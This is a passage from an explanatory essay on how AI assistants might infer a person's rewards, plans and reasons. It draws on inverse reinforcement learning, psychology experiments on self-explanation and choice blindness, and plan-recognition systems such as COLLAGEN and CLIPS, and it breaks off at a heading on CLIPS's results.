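Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible if people follow a version of Boltzmann choice that looks ahead. Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely Ana is to take each action in each state. The observer can still choose any numbers v for how good her prospects are in each state, and this reward will fit:

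f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that she takes it, and λ measures the randomness in her choices. E[v(s′)] is the average value of her prospects in the next state, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose λ is 1 and Ana studies on 73% of Thursdays. The observer can conclude only that studying is worth 1 more to her than going out, counting everything that follows. She might enjoy studying more by 1 and gain nothing from it later. Or she might enjoy it less by 4 and expect it to leave her better off by 5. She would study equally often in both cases, though studying is an end in the first and a means in the second. In general, with n states and k actions in each, the reward contains n × k numbers, and her behaviour leaves n of them undetermined.

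A change in circumstances can distinguish these cases. If the college cancels the exam, an Ana who enjoys studying will still study on 73% of Thursdays, while an Ana who studies only to pass will do so on about 2%. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. An extra assumption can also remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, that some known policy earns zero on average in every state. That policy might be to decide by coin toss every evening, but nothing in Ana's behaviour would show that it earns zero.

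Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the ambiguity is harmless if a machine uses the reward in the environment it learned from, but they can't guarantee that the reward will work elsewhere. An assistant could therefore serve Ana well for months with either account of her Thursdays, but keep booking study rooms after the college cancelled the exam.

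### When the model of the person is wrong

These results assume that the observer knows how Ana turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate show that the standard models tolerate some errors in this assumption, but that a small error in the assumed discount factor, or in what her actions lead to, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose the exam is 30 weeks away, an evening of study has a reward of -1 for Ana, and her choices suggest that the evening's eventual benefit is worth 2 to her today. The benefit when it arrives is then 9.3 if her weekly discount factor is 0.95, but 47 if it is 0.9.

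Misjudging how random Ana's choices are is less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this amounts to multiplying every reward by the same number, so her options stay in the same order. People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human error assume a fixed policy, but Ana may discover in April that she learns anatomy faster from diagrams.

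### A rational Ana and her opposite

Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others in which more accurate models of human error led to more accurate inferred rewards. A machine might therefore try to learn both the reward and the person's errors from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this can't work without further assumptions.

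They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). At least three pairs explain why Ana studies:

| Her planner | Her reward | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | Study 1, concert 0 | Studies |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | Study −1, concert 0 | Studies |
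| Studies whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | Studies |

The anti-rational planner in the middle row, written −p, treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If we give it the opposite reward, the minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

This works for any planner and any reward, including ones with realistic biases. Watching Ana in new environments doesn't help either, because the two pairs produce the same behaviour in all of them. But an assistant that believed Ana was anti-rational would conclude that she hates studying and keeps choosing it by mistake, so it would try to get her to the concert.

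Preferring simpler explanations does not rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs hardly changes the length, so the rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally simple. They also prove that accounts like the one in the bottom row are among the simplest possible, at least in programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that an account people would endorse is longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

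Unless an assistant makes an assumption about the planner, some reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

Yet people judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. A machine would also need some to judge people's aims.

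### One act, three plans

Describing Ana by plans doesn't get rid of the minus signs. She could intend to fail the exam and always choose the means least likely to make her fail. She would then borrow the right book, study every Thursday and pass.

Everyday ambiguities matter more in practice. Suppose Ana asks the hospital for a copy of her employment record. She may need it to register for the exam, apply for a mortgage or apply for a job at another hospital. If all three plans require the record, an observer can't tell from her request which one is more likely. An observer who gave them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% before her request would give them the same probabilities afterwards.

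Ana may also have no plan, and may just be curious because a colleague mentioned that the records are often wrong. Suppose 90% of staff have none of the three plans, and 1 in 20 of them asks for the record anyway. If the remaining 10% are divided among the plans in the same proportions as before, there is a 31% chance that Ana has none of these plans, and the probability of the exam plan is only 34%. A program that considers only the three plans would overestimate that probability.

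In one of the block-stacking problems used by Gusmão and colleagues, a language model given a single move assigned equal probability to every goal on the list, even though the list already excluded every other arrangement of the blocks.

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) measured how useful such a list is. Their robot helps someone cook by taking turns at the steps of a recipe. In 967 simulated trials, a human gave two vague preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", then cooked one of 30 recipes without making mistakes or changing her mind. The robot inferred the dish from her preferences and actions. In some versions, it could also ask a question when it was uncertain enough to justify interrupting.

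| What the robot knew in advance | Unnecessary steps per meal without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the recipes nor how people cook them | 4.90 | 4.10 |
| The 30 recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| The recipes and many ways of cooking each | 0.12 | 0 |

The list improved the robot's actions more than its guesses. When the robot could ask questions, its top guess was right 75% of the time without the list and 64% with it. Adding the ways of cooking each dish raised this to 95%. Knowing how people usually pursue a goal may therefore be more useful than knowing which goals are possible.

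### What the structure of plans contributes

Plan models need assumptions as much as reward models do, but some of the assumptions that come with plans are useful, such as that people carry the same goals from one situation to another. If the library closes, an assistant that has learned that Ana wants to pass the exam can look for another quiet room, but one that has learned a reward for Thursdays in the library can't. A reward for passing would transfer just as well, but her behaviour may not show which of the two rewards is right. A program limited to goals such as passing an exam rules out the library reward from the start.

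Plans also have sub-goals, which can suggest what the whole plan is. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The 100 participants could guess any English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 words. The researchers' program treats part of a word as a sub-goal. When the blocks spell INK, it might propose PINK, then simulate how a player spelling PINK would act. If the player puts a T on top of the P, PINK becomes unlikely, because she would have to move the T again to reach the P.

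Although this program tracked only two guesses at a time, it matched people's guesses better than one that considered every possible word. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, it scored 0.35 and the exhaustive program 0.31, while two groups of people scored 0.44 when compared with each other. On average, it gave the correct word a probability of about 15%, compared with less than 1% for a random choice from at least 145 words. The program also needed good assumptions about which words were likely. Using word frequencies from ordinary text made the match much poorer, because people expect a wider range of words in a word game.

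A third source of help is knowledge of the limits of human planning. According to the theory of resource rationality, behaviour that looks irrational is often a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, spare people the effort of planning when time is short. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that building this theory into models of human decisions "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Such models can also give more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, so Ana's decision in March would count for more than her mood an hour before a concert.

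Resource rationality excludes the anti-rational Ana because it assumes that people use their limited resources to get what they want. It can't exclude her for needing more mental effort, since finding the worst option is as hard as finding the best. This assumption is normative, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. It is very plausible, but behaviour alone can't confirm it.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could, in practice, derive human biases by working out which shortcuts suited our ancestors' environments. They add that this approach would wrongly treat people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. By contrast, the only assumption in a model of Ana might be that she looks just a few steps ahead, in which case she should make more mistakes in long plans than in short ones.

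### Learning tasks from a few examples

Some programs learn an entire task, including the order of its steps, from very few examples. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) represents tasks as automata. Like the reward machine for Ana's Thursdays, an automaton moves between states as events occur, but it only accepts or rejects the whole sequence of events.

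In their example, an agent on a grid has to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. It slips into water, then makes a detour to a drying tile. If the task were only to recharge safely, the agent would probably have gone straight to the charger. The program therefore marks the direct route as a failure and looks for a simple automaton that would reject it, such as one that requires the agent to dry off before recharging. It gives each candidate task φ a score, where lower is better:

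U(φ) = size(φ) + surprise(φ)

Size is the length of the task's description. Surprise is higher when the agent's actions are less likely for someone pursuing that task. The program found a probable task within six attempts when given one unfinished recording and hints about the charger and the lava. It also learned the drying rule from two complete recordings without those hints. But it can't learn rules that never affect behaviour. If the map contained no lava, for example, it couldn't learn that the agent avoids lava.

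This reasoning again assumes that the agent doesn't take detours without a reason. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) uses a similar assumption to narrow down the possible formulas, by generating more efficient routes that the person could have taken. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses a related logic to rank imperfect demonstrations, and its method outperformed a leading form of IRL.

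These programs can easily learn the wrong structure. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) tried to recover rules from records that contained errors. One rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning comes on at the next step. None of the three methods they compared recovered this rule in any of four tests. In three of the tests, their own method instead learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied.

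That rule leaves out the temperature and swaps the condition and the consequence. The same swap would turn "every Thursday, Ana studies" into "whenever Ana studies, it is Thursday", which she could satisfy by never studying. The new method recovered part of the rule in five of six tests with other formulas. An older method also did much better once the user specified which facts the rule had to mention.

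### When people don't share the assumptions

A model that can express more also needs more assumptions. For any history of behaviour, there is some utility function that fits it, and whatever Ana does, a plan to do exactly that would fit too. A program therefore needs some reason to prefer explanations that would also apply to what she does next week.

People supply such reasons from what they know of one another, but that knowledge varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

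If shared culture helps people guess one another's goals, as Zhi-Xuan suggested on the Alignment Forum, an assistant will probably make more mistakes with people whose culture it knows less well. An assistant that has learned mainly from people who move for their careers may take Ana's request for her employment record as a sign of ambition, but she is actually looking for a job near her mother because her family expects it.

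### Data, ambiguity and harm

Plans can be easier to learn than rewards when the assumptions are right. Cao and colleagues assume that an observer has watched someone in every state infinitely often, while Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needed one or two recordings. But their program had to consider only a few colours of tile. When Ghose and colleagues' robot knew many ways of cooking each recipe, it inferred the dish with a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences, 10,000 for each recipe, and nobody has 10,000 recordings of people like Ana registering for an exam.

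Language models can supply some of this knowledge, as they did for the other versions of the robot. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes, removes and ranks possible goals during a conversation. When Ghose and colleagues tested this method without a list of recipes, its top guess was right 57% of the time, about the same as their robot's top guess before the robot asked any questions. But the method took 13.4 unnecessary steps per meal, compared with 4.9 for their robot. The method didn't plan ahead or use the human's past actions to choose its own.

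In principle, behaviour leaves as much ambiguity about plans as about rewards. But ambiguity about plans is easier to reduce, because an assistant can look for evidence that distinguishes one possible plan from another. If Ana starts viewing flats, the mortgage becomes more likely. The assistant could also ask her. In the cooking test without a list, asking an average of about two questions per meal raised the accuracy of the robot's top guess from 57.5% to at least 75%.

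Either kind of mistake can be harmful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when someone doesn't choose as the model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be her own. A slightly wrong discount factor could therefore distort an assistant's advice for months while nothing Ana did looked odd. Inferring the wrong plan can do more damage at once, for example if the assistant sends her employment record to a mortgage lender. But that mistake is also likely to be noticed sooner, because her next steps won't fit the plan, provided the program can conclude that none of its plans fits. If the exam isn't on its list, it may switch to the job at another hospital and assign that plan just as high a probability.

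## Are the reasons people give for acting good evidence of their plans?

An assistant that can't tell why Ana wants her employment record can ask her, and she will almost certainly have an answer. How much the answer reveals about her plans depends on how well people know their own reasons. Philosophers have mostly assumed that people know them well, but several famous experiments suggest otherwise.

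### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but she argued that there would be no intentional action if nobody ever gave any other. People can often ask "Why?" again about the answer. In her example, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing a house's supply.

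Suppose a friend finds Ana drawing the bones of a hand and asks why. Ana says she is learning their names. When the friend keeps asking why, she says she is revising for the exam in June, and then that she is going to be a nurse. Her answers run from means to ends, so reversing them gives her plan, from the career to the drawing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Anscombe saw no sharp distinction between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to "why?", which is why Ana can move so easily from what she is doing now to what she will do later. Her answers leave out side effects, such as any effect on the staff shortage on her ward, and gaps in her plan, such as how she will get to the exam hall.

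Anscombe gave a test for each link. Someone who does one thing so that another will happen can't also accept that the second won't happen if she does the first. Suppose Ana says she is keeping Thursdays free in order to study at the library, and her assistant points out that the library now closes early on Thursdays. She should dispute this or change her plans. If she agrees and carries on as before, she wasn't keeping Thursdays free in order to study there.

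### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose giving up the Thursday shift gave Ana an evening to study and got her away from a colleague she dislikes. Either advantage would justify the decision. If she says she did it to study, she gives a good reason for the decision, but it may not be why she made it.

Davidson argued in 1963, in an essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Someone can have a desire and a belief that would justify an action, and perform it, without having acted for that reason. Saying that she acted "because" of a reason must therefore mean more than that the reason justifies the action. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's main argument was that there was no real alternative.

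An assistant needs to know which reason caused the person to act. If the colleague moves to another hospital, Ana may want her shift back, but only if she gave it up to avoid him.

Davidson later recognised that a cause of the right kind is not quite enough to make an action intentional. For example, a climber might want to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and know that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't do it intentionally. Speaks describes a possible repair, which requires that the person keep guiding the movement and that its further effects come about according to a plan.

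Davidson's view also makes it puzzling that people can say why they acted without looking for evidence, because they usually need evidence to know what caused something. He accepted that evidence might occasionally show that someone was wrong about her reasons. Psychologists have since argued that such mistakes are common.

### Explaining a choice seconds later

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

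In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, usually within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he questioned them. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone. All of these people said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

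Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women made four judgements about the applicant and said how each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who hadn't read the application guessed how such details would influence these judgements. For judgements of intelligence, the women's reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how much the women liked the applicant, their reports correlated at −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly.

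If Ana explains herself this way, an assistant may learn nothing from her answer. Suppose it thinks study and the colleague are equally likely to be her real reason. If she would say "study" 90% of the time when that was true and 30% of the time when it wasn't, her answer raises the probability that study is the real reason to 75%. But if she would say "study" 90% of the time in either case because it sounds more respectable, the probability stays at 50%.

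These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about why they act. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected mistakes, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A hidden influence can also be one cause among several. In another of their studies, people memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share who gave a related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. About half of those who gave a related answer would therefore have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation.

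Critics who reanalysed the job application study found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. Also, the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, because the stockings were identical, whereas Ana has an obvious reason to study.

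### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

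Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others fitted only the face the participant had chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. On average, people were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining the swapped faces as when explaining their real choices.

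Later experiments have found very different detection rates. In Singapore, 32 people noticed 16.9% of 160 swapped faces at once, but three-quarters of the participants had reported a swap by the time the experimenters asked about general problems (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*). *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people caught 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point. When experimenters altered people's ratings of how sympathetic they found someone, participants detected 40.5% of the changes (*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*).

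Many people in choice blindness experiments may notice the swaps and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but could identify 84% afterwards. Their pupils widened at the swaps, even at those they didn't mention. Ten people never objected, yet later identified 6.7 of their eight swaps on average, and nine of them said they had thought the false pictures were part of the experiment. Blindness may be more common with faces, since participants in a second experiment that used them could identify only 43% of the swaps afterwards.

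This is encouraging evidence of self-knowledge, but it doesn't make the stated reasons any more reliable. Eight of the ten silent participants admitted that they had explained choices they knew they hadn't made. If Ana's assistant asked why she had chosen a Tuesday class when she had really chosen Wednesday, she might give a reason anyway, particularly if correcting the mistake seemed like too much trouble.

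*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the kind of judgement that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the worse answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". As in Grassi's experiments, some people who had not objected to any swaps described them afterwards.

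Wu treats this as a threat to RLHF and shows that errors in the data can be hard to spot. Reversing a tenth of the preferences used to train a small reward model lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, though reversing about a sixth halved the difference in reward between good and bad answers. In the experiment, however, the swaps came after people had chosen, so their original preferences were still on record and only their explanations were wrong. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on training data that includes reasons than on plain comparisons, and it doesn't show how often people give false reasons when nobody is deceiving them.

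### Reasons people will stand by

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber accept that people often find their reasons after the fact. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and that in doing so they take responsibility for what they did and let others know what to expect of them. If Ana tells her manager that she gave up the shift to study, she invites the manager to judge her by that reason, whatever first prompted her.

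What an assistant may infer from her statement depends on how it reads it:

| Reading of "I gave up the shift to study" | What the assistant may infer |
|---|---|
| A report of what caused her decision | She will probably want the shift back if the college cancels the exam |
| A guess at what usually causes such decisions | Little that a colleague couldn't have told it |
| A justification she will stand by | She accepts studying as a proper use of the evening, and may welcome a reminder |

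On the third reading, a false explanation of what someone did can become a good guide to what they will do. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face carried the new preference into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Ana may have given up the shift to avoid her colleague, but after telling everyone it was for the exam, she starts to study. An assistant can therefore give someone a plan by suggesting a reason. If it asks Ana, "Was that so you could study?", the question may be part of why she agrees.

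### What a reason adds to a preference

Franz Dietrich and Christian List give a formal account of how reasons lie behind preferences in *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013). They suppose that a person attends to only some properties of her options at any time. These are her motivating reasons, the considerations in whose light she acts. Her preferences follow from how she weighs one set of properties against another:

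x ≽ᴍ y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

M is the set of properties she is attending to, and M(x) is the subset that option x has. The left side means that she likes x at least as much as y while attending to M. The right side means that the properties in M(x) weigh at least as much as those in M(y). Dietrich and List derive this from two main conditions. The first is that she is indifferent between options that don't differ in any property she attends to. The second is that attending to an extra property can't change her preference between two options that both lack it.

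Suppose that on Thursday Ana can study, go to a concert or work a shift. Studying helps her pass, the concert is fun and the shift pays. She always values passing more than fun, fun more than pay, and pay more than getting nothing.

| What she attends to | Her order of preference |
|---|---|
| Passing, fun and pay | Study, concert, shift |
| Fun and pay | Concert, shift, study |
| Passing and pay | Study, shift, concert |

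If she forgets about the exam for an evening, studying drops from her most preferred option to her least preferred, though she weighs everything as before. If she said "I just wanted some fun", an assistant could infer that she hadn't been thinking about the exam, and that mentioning it might change her mind. The theory doesn't treat commitment as a separate factor, so her decision in March affects what she does only if she attends to it. A modeller could add "it's what I planned" as a property of studying, but would still have to explain why she should keep attending to that property on a tempting evening.

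Some researchers now train reward models on reasons as well as preferences, such as whether someone preferred a robot's slower route because it was smoother, safer or more predictable. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that labels for people's reasons helped its robot balance efficiency against what people liked. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) lets people give several safety reasons for one preference about sequences generated by a learned world model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also pairs each comparison with a rationale.

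In *RationalRewards* (2026), which concerns generated images, a language model is given a person's choice of image and writes a rationale to match. The rationale may help a second model predict preferences, but it is an outsider's guess, like those of the people who never read the job application. Even a sincere label such as "smoother" describes only a quality of one route. An assistant can't tell from it where the person is going or what she wants to do there, so it would need further answers to build a chain like Ana's.

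### Stating and showing

A machine could also learn from people's choices instead of their explanations. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the choices and another only the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

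| What the agent had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen examples of a person's choices were enough to work as well as their written instructions. Claude's own instructions did almost as well as the choices, so the difficulty seems to lie in how people write about their preferences, not in putting preferences into words at all. Human instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, they picked the better one 56% of the time, not clearly better than chance.

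Still, the instructions produced two-thirds as much improvement as the choices, 6 points compared with 9. Lotteries also favour learning from choices, because the new choices closely resembled the old ones and none was a step towards anything else. Ana's past Thursdays might not reveal that she has an exam in June, but she could say so in one sentence. Ellis and Huang didn't test plans, and they suggest studying cases where people's statements and choices differ, for example because people give too much weight to the present.

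### Steps ahead and past choices

The evidence gives least support to people's explanations of why they liked one thing better than another, especially when the options were similar or some time has passed. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what influenced them. They expect explanations to be more accurate when people follow rules they have learned, as university admissions officers do. If Ana says she called a doctor because a patient's temperature had passed the hospital's limit, she is probably right, though a colleague could have given the same explanation.

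Ana's statements about what she is going to do next are different from the reasons she gives for acting. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people can observe the process by which they reach a decision, but they accept that people have a great deal of private knowledge. This includes Ana's knowledge that she intends to register on Friday. She can report that intention without knowing what caused it, and no outsider could guess the day. People often fail to do what they intend, so her statement is better evidence of her plan than of what will happen. The experiments on false explanations all concerned choices or judgements people had already made, so they give little reason to distrust her statement, but they don't show that such statements are accurate either.

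A reason for a future step falls between the two. Someone who says "I'm registering so that I can take the exam" could be using a respectable reason to hide that she wants to please her mother. An assistant can use Anscombe's test and ask what she would do if registering no longer led to the exam. It can also ask for her reasons before she chooses. Wu recommends that annotators state their criteria before they commit to an answer, which at least prevents them from inventing criteria to fit the result.

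When Ana requests her employment record, "What are you going to do with it?" is a better question than "What made you think of that?" If she says she will send it to the college with her registration on Friday, the assistant learns the next step of her plan and can check by the weekend whether she took it.

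## What have assistants that reason about their users' plans achieved?

An assistant that knows Ana is going to register for her exam on Friday still has to work out whether to fill in the form, remind her or leave her to it. Around 1990, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner introduced the SharedPlan, a model of how two people plan an activity together. Researchers later used it to design software that helps with plans.

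### Helping as a shared plan

Grosz and Sidner started from Martha Pollack's account of one person's plan. On that account, Ana has a plan to register if she believes certain steps amount to registering, believes she can do each step, and intends both to do each one and to register by doing them. Two people who plan together also need mutual beliefs, which means roughly that each believes something, believes the other believes it, and so on.

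Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, found this first version too narrow. It divided every joint activity directly into actions by one person, and it didn't account for people's commitment to their partner's success. It also left unclear what people have in mind when they don't yet know how to do what they have agreed on. In the revised theory, a group has a collaborative plan when three conditions hold:

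- The members mutually believe in a recipe for the activity, which may be incomplete.
- Each member intends that the group carry out the activity, and that the others succeed in their parts.
- The members have plans for the parts, either alone or together.

In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Neither needs to know how the other will cook, and Kate may settle on mushroom puffs before she has found a recipe. But they can't both use the same pan at once, so each has to watch for conflicts with the other's plan and mention any they find.

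The second condition uses "intention" more broadly than usual, since people usually intend only their own actions. Kate can't intend to make Dan's lasagne, but she can intend that he succeed, and if she does, she won't take the only large pan while he needs it. An assistant that met this condition would consider the user's share of the work as well as its own. It wouldn't book Ana's boiler repair for Thursday morning if she were collecting her documents then while it filled in the form. Grosz and Kraus offer the theory as a specification for designing such agents, and don't claim that it fully describes how people collaborate.

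### A video recorder with a plan

*COLLAGEN* (Rich, Sidner and Lesh, 2000) describes software that implements part of the theory. The software stores the user and agent's shared plan as a tree, and keeps a separate stack of the goals they are currently working on. In one application, the agent helps a user operate a video recorder. When she says she wants to record a programme, the software looks up a recipe with three steps: display the recording schedule, add the programme, and report a conflict if there is one. The agent displays the schedule, finds that the next step requires the name of a programme, and asks her which one she wants.

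The tree is also useful after an interruption. In another application, a user goes to lunch while building a table and asks when she returns where they left off. The agent tells her which column she was working on and that this work is part of making the table.

Early versions required users to announce each goal before doing anything towards it. Rich and colleagues added plan recognition so that users wouldn't have to. After each action, the program looks for the smallest addition to the current plan that would explain it. If there is only one, the program adopts it. If there are several, it waits for the next action or asks the user. This is much easier than inferring a plan from scratch, because the program already has a record of what the user is working on and can ask before the possibilities multiply.

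Developers still had to write a recipe for everything a user might want to do. The standard agent also did the next step itself whenever it could, which doesn't help a student who is supposed to be learning it. Rich and colleagues illustrate their agents with sample conversations but report no measurements of how much the agents helped, and they describe all of them as research prototypes.

### CLIPS

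If an action fits two plans, Collagen can't calculate which is more probable. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, an assistant that can calculate this by combining shared plans with inverse planning. Its main test was a game in which a human wants one of four gems. Coloured doors block the way to many of the gems, and each key opens one door of its own colour. A robot can fetch keys and unlock doors for the human, but it can't collect gems.

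CLIPS controls the robot as follows:

1. It begins by treating all the possible goals as equally likely.
2. For each goal, it works out what the human and the robot should both do, as if the human were planning for the two of them. It expects the human to follow this joint plan, with some random errors.
3. It assumes that the human may voice part of the plan. It lists small sets of actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and writes each as a formal command. A language model then estimates how likely someone with that command in mind would be to use the human's actual words.
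4. It updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, using what the human has done and said.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that are still possible.

In simplified form, the fourth step is:

P(g | acts, words) ∝ P(g) · P(acts | g) · P(words | g)

Here g is a goal, and the last two terms are the probabilities that someone with that goal would act and speak as the human did. Treating the human as planning for both players also means the robot doesn't have to reason about what she believes about its estimate of her goal.

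In one of the problems, the human asks for the red key when there are three red keys on the map. Taken literally, any of them would do. CLIPS infers that she is trying to reach the yellow gem, and fetches Key 2, which she needs to get there. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the inference works:

| Goal | Probability of her steps so far | Probability of her words | Probability of the goal |
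|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem, which needs Key 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 73% |
| A gem that needs Key 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12% |
| A gem that needs Key 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12% |
| A gem that needs no red key | 0.6 | 0.01 | 2% |

The robot can't tell the first goal from the last by her steps alone, or tell the first three apart by her words alone. Suppose the game will take 6 more moves if the robot fetches the right key and 12 if it doesn't. The expected number of remaining moves is then about 7.6 if it fetches Key 2, compared with 11.3 for either of the other keys.

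CLIPS minimises expected cost, so it can also help without being sure of the goal. When the human asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the one that leads to both gems she might want. When she asks for one red key but needs two, it fetches both.

The robot must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the human wants. Suppose she is equally likely to want either of two gems, and a helpful robot would move on 80% of turns if she wanted the first but on only 20% if she wanted the second, which she needs little help to get. A robot that stood still for two turns and counted this as evidence would become 94% confident that she wanted the second gem, so it would go on standing still. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on the human's actions and words. An assistant would make the same mistake if it concluded that Ana wasn't taking an exam because it had never helped her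 with one.

### How well CLIPS did

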